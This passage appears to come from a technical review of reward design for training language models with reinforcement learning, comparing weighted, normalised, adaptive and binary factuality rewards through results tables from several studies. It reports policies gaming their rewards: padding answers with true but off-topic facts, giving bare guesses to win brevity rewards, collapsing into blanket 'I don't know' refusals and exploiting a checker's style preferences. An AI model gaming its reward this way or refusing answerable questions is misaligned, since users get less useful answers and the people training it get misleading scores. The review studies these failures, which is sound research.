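Yuan and colleagues repeated the test with citations. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ASQA and ELI5 with two equally weighted rewards, one for correctness and one that combined citation recall and precision.

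| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ASQA correctness | ASQA citations | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.80 | 54.74 | 21.67 | 38.87 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 60.01 | 90.29 | 14.83 | 71.71 |

The citation score nearly doubled on ELI5, while correctness fell by almost a third. The same weights raised both scores on ASQA. The pattern was the same for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with smaller changes on ELI5.

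In one failure, the passages contained the correct answer, "Rob Davies". The policy cited the relevant passage but wrote a fluent description of the Department of Trade and Industry without naming him. Finding and citing a relevant passage is easier than extracting the one fact that answers the question.

The earlier results from Huang and colleagues suggest why the datasets differ. The passages they retrieved contained 58% of the listed facts for ASQA and 9% for ELI5. A sentence that sticks closely to its source is therefore much more likely to contain an answer on ASQA than on ELI5.

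Their removal experiments fit this explanation. They used rejection sampling, with a separate model for each dataset:

| Rewards used | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation recall | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitating ChatGPT only) | 34.8 | 69.3 | 12.8 | 49.4 |
| Correctness and citations | 40.2 | 77.7 | 11.9 | 61.3 |
| Citations only | 39.8 | 79.4 | 11.2 | 62.9 |
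| Correctness only | 41.3 | 49.5 | 13.6 | 41.1 |

The citation rewards alone raised correctness by five points on ASQA, nearly as much as all three rewards together, but lowered it on ELI5. Training for correctness alone made the citations worse on both datasets.

An easy component therefore becomes harmful when the policy can satisfy it with answers that fail the harder one.

In a third experiment, Yuan and colleagues used helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores from a single learned reward model as the components. These scores mostly rose together. Qwen's average score rose from 57.9 to 78.9 with equal weights and to 79.5 with adaptive weights, which change during training. Llama's rose from 77.8 to 81.0 with equal weights and to 81.6 with adaptive weights.

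This fits the diagnosis, since weights matter little when every component favours the same answers. But the same reward model supplied both the training and test scores, so the experiment could not detect a policy that had learned to exploit all three components at once.

### Why a smaller weight may not help

One possible remedy is to give the harder component more weight. Yuan and colleagues tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length. Average accuracy reached 45.9%, up from 37.5% but still well below the 55.9% before training.

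With those weights, a correct answer that fails on both format and length earns 1.5, the same as a wrong answer that satisfies both. Yuan and colleagues did not report a run with a larger fixed weight on accuracy.

GRPO can also cancel the weight altogether. Suppose that no response in a group is correct, so that the rewards differ only in an easy component with score s and weight w. Standardising the group's rewards then gives:

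(w·s − w·mean(s)) / (w·sd(s)) = (s − mean(s)) / sd(s)

On a problem that the policy can't solve, the weight of a format reward makes no difference, so a weight of 0.01 pushes the policy as hard as a weight of 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this effect in models that act over many steps and receive a small extra reward at each one. Training collapsed at every weight tested across a tenfold range.

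In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues tested a much more lopsided weighting. They rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and responses shorter than 200 tokens. They also trained on correctness alone, a control that Yuan and colleagues did not report. The table gives the share of problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved at least once in four attempts.

| Reward | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
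|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.0% | 479 |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 328 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 13.8% | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 20.2% | 40 |

With equal weights, the policy learned to give a bare guess. Even at nine to one, the brevity reward removed most of the benefit of training. The same weighting worked for a larger model, Qwen3-4B, in another test where the easy reward was for negative answers, so a weighting that is safe in one setting may fail in another.

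Li and colleagues also prove a simple version of the result. Suppose that one kind of response always earns the easy reward, another earns the hard reward with probability ρ, and no response earns both. With equal weights of 1, their expected rewards are 1 and ρ. In an idealised GRPO that follows the average update, the policy ends up producing only the easy kind, even if ρ is 0.9 and the policy strongly favours the hard kind at the start. Real policies can produce far more than two kinds of response, but the proof shows that training can favour the easy component simply because its reward is earned more reliably, even if that component isn't faulty.

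### Normalising each component first

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to a different loss of information. Suppose GRPO compares two responses using two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the responses' total rewards are 0 and 1, their training signals are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the signals are the same, although the better response satisfied both rewards instead of one.

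Their method standardises each component within the group, adds the results, then rescales the sums across the whole batch. Before the rescaling, the signals for totals of 0 and 2 become −1.41 and +1.41. Ichihara and colleagues had used similar normalisation for translation in 2025.

GDPO did better than GRPO in most comparisons. In a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-1.5B, GDPO reached 32.8% average accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO, averaged over five runs. The researchers then trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, with rewards for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. Its accuracy on AIME was 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO.

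GDPO thus avoided nearly all of the damage on AIME, but early training still favored the easy component. Under both methods, the length reward was almost at its maximum within about 100 steps, and correctness dropped as the length reward rose.

Normalising doesn't account for which component matters more. If seven of eight responses in a group are correctly formatted but wrong, and the eighth is correct but badly formatted, every total is 1, so GRPO gets no signal. GDPO gives the correct response +2.47 for correctness and −2.47 for format, and each of the others −0.35 and +0.35, so every response's total is zero and GDPO gets no signal either.

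Li and colleagues found that normalising each component did not prevent collapse in their brevity test, where Qwen3-1.7B solved 15.1% of the problems. Yuan and colleagues had a better result in their mathematics experiment, where GDPO with equal weights reached an average accuracy of 52.5%, compared with 37.5% for GRPO. However, GDPO's accuracy was still lower than the accuracy before training.

PPO reached 54.3% with the same equally weighted sum. If adding the components were enough to cause the collapse, PPO should have collapsed too. GRPO's standardisation may therefore have contributed. Alternatively, PPO may not have trained as far, since its format score reached only 53.5%.

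A more direct test is to reward the easy component only when the model also satisfies the hard one, so that a short wrong answer gets no reward. Liu and colleagues applied this condition to the length reward when training DeepSeek-R1-7B with GDPO. Accuracy on AIME was 57.7% with the condition and 53.1% without it, compared with 55.4% before training. However, the condition also increased the share of responses over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

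Li and colleagues used a similar rule in their brevity test. With this rule, Qwen3-1.7B solved 45.3% of the problems, close to the 48.1% from training on correctness alone, and its responses were a third shorter. This is the best evidence in these experiments that the damage came from rewarding easy successes in failed answers. But a designer must choose which component comes first or run a preliminary test to find out.

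### Adaptive weights and faulty components

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to change the weights during training. They raise a component's weight when its average score is low compared with the others, when its scores vary a lot, or when it has stopped improving. The other weights fall so that the average weight stays at 1.

In the mathematics experiment with GRPO, this produced an average accuracy of 60.7%, compared with 37.5% with equal weights. Format and length scores were about 70%, compared with 94% with equal weights. The policy gave up some easy reward for accuracy, as expected from the diagnosis.

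The size of the gain is less certain. AIME makes up a third of the average but had only 30 problems. The researchers ran each problem 32 times, but the policy always chose its most probable next token, so the repetitions added little information. Other settings of the method gave averages between 54.5% and 60.7%, all above the average with equal weights but not all above that of the untrained model.

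Adaptive weights also can't fix a faulty reward component, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not validate the rewards. The method may even make a faulty component more harmful. If a score is low because the judge rejects good answers, the method raises that score's weight and pushes the policy harder to satisfy the judge.

One of Yuan and colleagues' results is suspect for this reason. With adaptive weights, Llama's correctness on ELI5 rose from 21.67 to 65.33, while Qwen reached only 23.50 with the same method. An entailment model judged whether each answer supported the listed claims. Huang and colleagues used a similar measure on different ELI5 questions and got 13.5 for ChatGPT and 13.6 for a Llama model trained on correctness alone. Yuan and colleagues' Llama may have learned to answer far better from 800 training questions, or it may have learned to write text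 that the entailment model accepts too easily. They reported no human evaluation that would show which happened.

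## Rewarding precision, detail and relevance together

In the citation experiments, a model checked each sentence against passages given to the policy. When a policy answers from memory, the evidence has to be found first. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-ended factual questions and used web searches to find the evidence. They trained the policy on several combinations of up to three reward components, for factual precision, detail and relevance. Each component is added once, at the end of the response, so reward density is the same for every combination.

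### How VeriScore checks claims

The precision and detail components both rely on VeriScore, a metric that Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, designed for long answers. It works in three steps:

1. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence, with the neighbouring sentences as context, and extracts the verifiable claims. Each claim describes one event or state, such as the founding of a company in a given year and place. The model skips advice, opinions and fiction.
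2. Each claim becomes a Google query, which returns up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a short snippet of text.
3. A language model decides whether the results support every part of the claim. If they contradict any part or leave it open, the claim counts as unsupported.

An unsupported claim may still be true. When annotators compared 320 claims with their search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for 42%. Results are often inconclusive for complex claims, because a snippet rarely confirms how two events are connected. A policy can therefore raise its score by dropping false claims, but also by keeping to plain, encyclopedia-style statements.

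VeriScore also doesn't check whether a claim answers the question. An earlier metric, SAFE, included a relevance check, but Song and colleagues left it out of VeriScore because they found that it also discarded verifiable claims.

The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per response, which is too slow for training. Chen and colleagues ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to less than five seconds. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to extract and check claims during training. For the final tests, they used the original version, with its different models.

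### The three components

The reward for an answer y to a question x is

R(x, y) = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

where

- T is the number of verifiable claims in the answer, and F is the number that the search results support;
- W is 1 if a judge rates the answer above the starting model's own answer, and 0 otherwise;
- λ and μ are the weights for detail and relevance.

A response earns −1 instead if it lacks the required format, a passage of reasoning followed by an answer. VeriScore checks only the answer.

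Suppose an answer contains 40 claims, 30 of them supported, and wins its comparison. If λ is 0.01 and μ is 0.1, it receives 0.73 for precision, 0.03 for detail and 0.10 for relevance, a total of about 0.87.

The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out that it also rewards detail. An answer with a single supported claim scores 0.5, while one with 20 claims, all supported, scores 0.95.

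The relevance component rewards the overall quality of an answer, apart from its factual accuracy, as either a win or a loss. To score an answer, the starting model writes its own answer to the same question and judges which of the two follows the instructions better and is of higher quality. It is instructed not to verify any facts.

Before reinforcement learning, the policy learned the format by imitating the most precise of ten answers that the starting model wrote to each of 3,000 questions. It then trained on about 4,000 further questions with a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A small weight on a reward therefore stays small, whereas the division in ordinary GRPO can cancel the weighting.

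### What each component changed

These results are averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, which was not used in training, preferred the policy's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
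| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims and added some supported ones, but it lowered the answers' win rate as judged by GPT-4o. Adding the detail component further improved precision and detail, as measured by VeriScore, but lowered the win rate again. Of the five policies, this one was the most precise and had the lowest win rate.

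Precision rose in that run because the policy added about eight supported claims per answer, while the number of unsupported claims stayed at about 10. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found that many of the added claims were true but general, and had little to do with the question.

They had seen an extreme case in an early experiment. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the policy answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and offered information on immigration law instead. Many correct facts about immigration law followed. (Wildes is best known for defending John Lennon against deportation.)

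Adding the relevance component to precision raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by less than two points. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model.

Part of the precision gain came from the imitation step, which alone raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9%, with a win rate of 51.0%, but cut the number of supported claims to 17.5. The researchers also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on fixed pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They chose the pairs for their difference in precision. DPO reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the main model, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Training for precision alone therefore made answers less appealing with both reinforcement learning and DPO.

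### Why off-topic facts pay

Adding true statements can raise precision without removing any errors, as with the longer answers in the 2023 experiment. If 30 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises the precision component from 30/41 to 40/51, or from 0.73 to 0.78.

The incentive is strongest when the policy has learned little about the subject. Suppose a genuine attempt at a biography gets 8 of 12 claims right, which earns 0.62. An answer with one correct fact about the person and 20 about the person's profession earns 0.95. The relevance component adds only 0.1, even if the genuine attempt wins its comparison and the other answer loses, so the irrelevant answer still earns more.

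Amatya and colleagues found answers of this kind when they trained a policy without the relevance component. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the policy wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The precision component scored this answer 0.93. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the policy described the Shaolin Temple in China, and that answer scored 0.84.

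They also found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the biographies from every method that produced long answers. Models evidently pad their answers under other kinds of training too. The share for Chen and colleagues' method was 36%, at the low end of the range, so the reward doesn't seem to have made padding unusually common in that reproduction. But answers with more padding tended to receive higher rewards.

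The relevance component helped even though it was worth at most 0.1, possibly because the four answers that the policy samples for a question are about equally precise on familiar subjects. The component's comparison with the starting model can then decide which of them training reinforces. On obscure subjects, differences in precision could easily outweigh the component.

The main model's results on six separate benchmarks fit this explanation. On Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult questions, its precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, the largest gain on any of the six, and supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. But its win rate was 47.1%, and this was the only benchmark where it was below 50%. Chen and colleagues don't report whether irrelevant claims caused the low win rate.

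### How much the detail weight matters

Detail and relevance pull against each other, much as completeness and relevance did in the 2023 experiment. Chen and colleagues did not calculate the trade-off, but it follows from their formula. The policy with the highest detail weight averaged 44.2 supported claims, compared with 23.5 for the starting model. That increase changes the detail component, before weighting, by

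log(1 + 44.2) − log(1 + 23.5) ≈ 0.61.

| Detail weight λ | Added reward | Equivalent in win probability at μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 6 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 0.061 | 61 percentage points |

At the higher weight, a policy that could make this change without losing precision would gain from it even if its chance of winning the comparison fell from 80% to 20%. At the lower weight, it would gain only if that chance fell by less than about six percentage points. This agrees with the measured win rates of 51.8% at the lower weight and 45.7% at the higher one.

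By the same arithmetic, in the comparison without the relevance component, going from 30.0 supported claims to 38.3 adds only about 0.002 to the reward at λ = 0.01. That seems too little to have caused the whole fall in win rate from 43.5% to 36.9%. Some of the fall may be chance variation between training runs, which the paper does not measure. The direction of the change is more believable than its size, because the win rate also fell at each step when the researchers added the detail reward to the precision and relevance rewards.

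### A broad judgement among narrow rewards

Adding a reward for detail did not stop the model from exploiting the reward for precision, because an irrelevant fact raises both scores. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, the relevance reward had penalised copying.

The component that did help, a judge that compares whole answers, was the least specific of the three. It can penalise an answer for changing the subject, poor organisation or an unhelpful tone, even if nobody listed those faults in advance. Chen and colleagues thus used a holistic reward for most qualities, but a narrow one for facts because they consider language-model judges unable to assess facts reliably in long answers.

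Their table doesn't show that the holistic part had to be so broad. They did not train on the relevance component alone or try a reward that counts a claim only if it is both supported and relevant. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the second approach. It added a component that requires each part of an answer to be necessary as well as correct, and raised the win rate on one medical benchmark from 10.6% to 68.0%.

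### How far the results can be trusted

Chen and colleagues did not have people evaluate the answers, citing the cost, which an earlier study had put at about $4 per response. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged relevance during training, while GPT-4o judged the final answers. The training and evaluation versions of VeriScore also relied on different models. The gains are therefore unlikely to come only from the quirks of one judge.

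The training and evaluation methods still share weaknesses. Neither version of VeriScore checks relevance, and both judges compared the policy's answers with those of the same starting model. A policy could do well in both comparisons by learning a style that language models tend to prefer, without being more useful to a reader.

Amatya and colleagues provide some of the missing human evidence about VeriScore. Two of them labelled 300 claims from their own experiments. On the claims where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Its precision scores are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. But a policy could raise its score by replacing true claims that VeriScore tends to reject with true claims that it tends to accept, without making the answer more accurate.

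An example from Chen and colleagues, about Bellevue Hospital in New York, illustrates how the answers can improve. The starting model's answer included an invented founder and an invented figure for annual emergency visits, and it described the philosopher W. V. Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained policy's answer left all of this out, gave the founding date as 1736, and described the emergency department only as among the busiest in the city. It also included remarks with little information, such as that the hospital's teaching role "underscores its importance in medical education".

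Other groups' attempts to repeat the gains have had mixed results. Amatya and colleagues raised precision by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on a set of everyday factual requests, compared with published gains of about 20 points on each. They also found no measurable benefit from the relevance component. But they trained for only 400 steps, about 11% of the original number, and updated a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. Their result shows that this reduced training does not deliver the gains, but it is weak evidence about the full method.

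In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used the three-part reward as a baseline for their own method. They measured F1, which combines precision with a score for including enough supported claims, and averaged it over five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 |
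| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 |

The reward clearly helped the Llama model that Chen and colleagues had used, but did little or nothing for the three Qwen models. F1 also doesn't measure relevance, so even Llama's gain could come partly from padding.

### A checklist of facts

Another recipe from 2025 pairs precision with coverage of particular facts instead of a count of claims. In *KLCF*, short for the method's full name, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, first had the starting model answer each training question eight times. They extracted the claims, checked them against Wikipedia, and kept the important supported ones as a checklist of about 11 facts per question. The policy then trained on three main components:

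- **Checklist recall:** the share of listed facts that the answer states correctly.
- **Checklist precision:** the share it gets right among the listed facts that it either states or contradicts.
- **Truthfulness:** the average score from a model that estimates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true.

None of these needs a web search during training. An irrelevant fact adds nothing to the checklist scores, though it can still raise the average for truthfulness. The reward also includes a general quality component with a small weight of 0.1, and penalties for excessive length and bad formatting.

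The researchers varied the three main weights while training Qwen2.5-14B. This table includes LongFact and Factory, two of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues also used. LongFact recall measures how close an answer comes to containing 64 supported claims.

| Weights (recall, precision, truthfulness) | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
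| None (starting model) | 61.4% | 68.5% | | |
| ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 72.9% | 67.2% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 77.6% | 70.4% | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 63.3% | 79.3% | 36.8% | 15.3% |

When truthfulness was the only main component, precision and recall on LongFact both rose, but the policy lost most of its comparisons with the starting model. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they rewarded precision alone. Li and colleagues attribute the result to excessive caution. That explanation fits the results on another benchmark, LongWiki, where recall fell from 66.1% to 36.9%, but on LongFact the policy made slightly more supported claims than before. Vague or irrelevant claims could explain the low win rate on LongFact, though Li and colleagues did not test for them.

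This run also included the general-quality component, which did not prevent the losses. That component came from a reward model with only 1 billion parameters, and the paper does not give the range of its scores, so it may have had little influence. The checklist components made a much bigger difference, which suggests that a narrow reward can keep a policy on topic if someone has specified which facts belong in the answer.

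Li and colleagues found the opposite effect from Meta when they rewarded the number of claims. Their reasoning model won 29.6% of its LongFact comparisons when trained on FActScore, an earlier measure of factual precision, and 70.3% when they also rewarded the number of claims. Different judging criteria may explain why the results differed. GPT-4.1 ranked their model's answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, which favours answers with more facts, while GPT-4o in the Meta experiment judged how well an answer followed the user's instructions.

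## One yes-or-no verdict on facts against a score for each claim

A claim-level score such as VeriScore gives partial credit, so an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores higher than one with 20 out of 40. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, first released in October 2025, describes a reward that covers only false statements and gives no partial credit. The whole response gets 1 if a checker finds no contradiction with retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. In the paper's experiments, this "binary retrieval-augmented reward" reduced false statements more than a claim-level score did and harmed the answers less.

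### How the checker reaches its verdict

The researchers took their training prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used GPT-4.1 to pick the prompts that call for checkable facts. For each prompt, they saved up to ten web pages from a Google search in advance, and they dropped prompts with fewer than three reliable pages.

During training, a keyword search selects eight passages of 512 tokens from the saved pages. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the passages, the prompt and the whole response. It then returns a brief reason and a score of 0 or 1, without first splitting the response into claims.

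The checker's instructions are to fail a response only if it clearly contradicts a passage, for example by giving a wrong date or name. The response can leave things out, and it can include statements that the passages don't mention, which VeriScore would count as unsupported. Missing evidence can therefore greatly lower a claim-level score, but it doesn't lower the binary reward. When Amatya and colleagues checked claims from biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article, the article supported only two fifths of the claims that a web search had supported. The drawback of the binary reward is that a false statement also passes if no passage covers the point.

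For short factual questions, the reward is 1 for a correct answer or a response of "I don't know", and 0 for a wrong answer.

### Results

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B separately with the binary reward, a claim-level VeriScore reward, and a holistic score from a language-model judge. In the table, long-form hallucination is the percentage of unsupported claims, averaged over biographies and questions about a wide range of often obscure subjects. Short-form hallucination is the percentage of wrong answers. AlpacaEval is a length-adjusted win rate judged by GPT-4.1. The last column averages ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming, including AlpacaEval.

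| Reward for Qwen3-8B | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval | Ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Holistic judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Claim-level score | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The holistic reward made long answers less factual and hardly changed the win rate. Factual accuracy seems to have had little effect on the judge's scores. In one example, correcting a response's factual error raised its score by only 0.1.

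The claim-level reward reduced long-form hallucination by about a third but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. The binary reward reduced hallucination slightly more and lowered the score by less than one point. Its advantage on long-form hallucination came almost entirely from biographies, where its rate was 45.8, against 51.7 for the claim-level reward. On the other set of questions, the rates were nearly equal, at 29.2 and 29.5. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the binary reward had a larger advantage, averaging a hallucination rate of 37.7 against 46.9, and its AlpacaEval score was also higher, at 43.0 against 38.4.

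The biographies became much shorter but lost little correct information. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Incorrect or unsupported claims therefore fell from about 21 to about five per biography.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

On short questions, the policy mostly replaced wrong answers with "I don't know." The tests were PopQA, which asks about well-known and obscure subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The shares of answers before training, and the shares of correct answers after it, are calculated from the paper's error rates and its accuracy on attempted questions.

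| Qwen3-8B | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA, after training | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA, before training | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA, after training | 44% | 28% | 28% |

Training also made the policy more accurate on the questions it tried to answer. It got 40.2% of these right on PopQA, up from 22.3%, and 60.9% on GPQA, up from 49.4%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

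This reward alone does not prevent the policy from refusing every question. If the policy has a probability p of being right, answering receives an average reward of p, while "I don't know" always receives 1, so refusing has the higher average reward even when p is 95%. The researchers credit the KL penalty with preventing this, because it penalizes the policy less for keeping its correct answers than for changing them.

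KnowRL, a method for short questions, gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. For a model with probability p of being correct, answering earns 3p − 1 on average, which is more than refusing earns if p is above two thirds. When Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce KnowRL, training collapsed into refusals despite this better-balanced reward in every run that used the published code's learning rate or skipped the preliminary imitation stage.

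### Padding under one reward, short answers under the other

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims. Sixteen are correct, and the retrieved documents contradict the other four. The two rewards respond differently to possible changes:

| Change to the answer | Share of claims supported | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0 |
| Add 20 safe, general facts | 0.90 | 0 |
| Correct two of the errors | 0.90 | 0 |
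| Correct or remove all four errors | 1.00 | 1 |
| Replace everything with one safe fact | 1.00 | 1 |

With partial credit, adding 20 safe facts raises the policy's reward as much as correcting two errors, and is usually easier. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, describes the same problem when the penalty depends on the share of false statements, and calls it "redundancy-induced dilution".

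The binary reward favours short answers. Padding an answer with true statements doesn't raise the reward, because they can't offset a contradiction, and each extra claim adds a chance of failure. If every claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting a document, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time, compared with 36% for 20 claims and 21% for 30.

When the KL penalty was weak (β = 0.001), the policy learned to exploit this by writing brief, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The claim in the paper's summary for general readers that models can't cheat with shorter answers is therefore too strong.

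The conference version of the paper adds a theoretical result that the binary reward makes responses with errors less probable but keeps the relative probabilities of error-free responses the same. Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so every error-free response gets the same factor. If one was three times as probable as another before training, it still is afterwards. With a graded score, small differences in reward would change that ratio.

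This result does not prevent answers from getting shorter, because short answers are more likely to be error-free. Suppose the starting policy writes a 30-claim answer 99% of the time and a two-claim answer 1% of the time, and each claim has an independent 90% chance of passing. About 4% of the long answers and 81% of the short ones are error-free, so short answers make up 16% of all error-free answers. A policy that never made an error and exactly preserved the starting policy's distribution over error-free answers would therefore write short answers 16 times as often as before.

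*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its policy also avoided errors by saying little. The researchers tried adding a reward for answers that a judge found more informative than the starting model's, but answers didn't become more detailed, perhaps because the judge preferred the short, accurate ones. Rewarding the number of claims made answers longer but raised the risk of false statements.

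An all-or-nothing reward can also give full credit to an answer with nothing to check. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer from supplied documents, with a focus on numbers. One copy of the model turns the answer's claims into questions, and another answers those questions from the documents without seeing the original answer. The reward is 0 if all the new answers match the original claims and −1 otherwise. By this formula, a response with no checkable claims gets 0, the best possible reward.

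### Which part of the binary reward matters

Unlike VeriScore, the binary reward gives no partial credit, penalises only contradictions, and uses a checker that reads the response as a whole. The researchers tested three variants that combine these features differently, and each one hurt answer quality or let the policy exploit the checker.

| Variant | Reward | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholded VeriScore | 1 if VeriScore is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | The score still depended on writing style, and answers became less useful |
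| Conflict-only VeriScore | Share of claims that the documents don't contradict | The policy wrote true but less relevant statements, and AlpacaEval fell |
| Rating | A score from 0 to 10 from the checker that gives the binary verdict | The policy exploited the checker's preference for certain styles |

The threshold variant shows that a yes-or-no reward is not enough if it tolerates errors. A response passes if at least half its claims are supported, so one safe fact is enough to offset each error. A response with 8 supported claims out of 20 fails, but adding four safe facts brings it to 12 out of 24, which passes.

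Ignoring unsupported claims wasn't enough either. The conflict-only score avoids noisy rewards when a search finds nothing relevant, because every response then gets the same reward. But it is still a share of claims, so adding safe facts still raises it.

The rating variant is the closest to the binary reward, since the same model reads the same passages and judges the whole response. The model is instructed to give a score of 8 to 10 when it is highly confident that there is no error, and 6 or 7 when it is moderately confident. A policy can therefore raise its score from 6 to 9 by making a response sound more reliable, without correcting anything. The binary reward would normally be 1 for both versions.

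The researchers conclude that the reward works because it judges the whole response and gives a binary score. The rating variant is evidence that the binary score matters, but the variants don't show that the checker has to read the response as a whole. A better test of that would extract the claims as VeriScore does and give a reward of 1 only if the documents contradict none of them.

### How fair the comparison is

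The claim-level reward appears to have been only the share of supported claims. The paper describes it that way when explaining the conflict-only variant and mentions no relevance component. In the Meta experiment, rewarding precision alone also lowered the win rate, and adding a relevance judge more than reversed the loss. A relevance component might therefore have prevented much of the 12.5-point loss on AlpacaEval.

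Most runs lasted 2,000 steps, but the researchers stopped the claim-level run at 1,000 to prevent further losses on the tests of general ability. Its hallucination rate might have fallen further with more training, so the binary reward's small lead on long answers could partly come from the binary run's extra steps. Stopping early presumably also made the claim-level reward's side effects look milder than they would have after a full run. Because the researchers used the general-ability tests to decide when to stop, those tests are also less independent as a final measure.

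The long-form evaluation, by contrast, gave the claim-level reward an advantage because it used the same instructions for extracting and checking claims as the claim-level training. The policy trained with the binary reward still did better, which makes it less likely that it had merely learned to satisfy its own checker.

The policy received one number per response under both rewards, so the comparison does not test the effect of giving rewards at more points in a response. The paper calls the VeriScore reward "dense", meaning that it can take many values. Testing the effect of more frequent rewards would require giving each claim's verdict at the end of the sentence that contains it, as Wu and colleagues did with their factuality reward, and comparing this with giving the sum of the same verdicts at the end of the response.

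### Later tests

Luo and colleagues compared the binary reward with Meta's three-part reward, which does include relevance, on five models. These are the average F1 scores:

| Model | Before training | Three-part reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

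The F1 scores for the two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, and neither reward is consistently better. The binary reward could still have an advantage in relevance or style, which F1 does not measure.

The more serious discrepancy is in precision. In the original experiment, hallucination in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. When Luo and colleagues trained the same model with the binary reward, its precision on biographies fell slightly, from 30.7% to 29.6%. They evaluated with VeriScore instead of FActScore, and their training may also have differed, but they did not reproduce the large original gain.

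Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested a stricter all-or-nothing reward, which fails a response if any sentence is unsupported, even if nothing contradicts it. They also prepared a list of key points for each question, to measure what the answers left out. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage of key points (0 to 1) | Factual sentences per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
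|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.4% | 0.46 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
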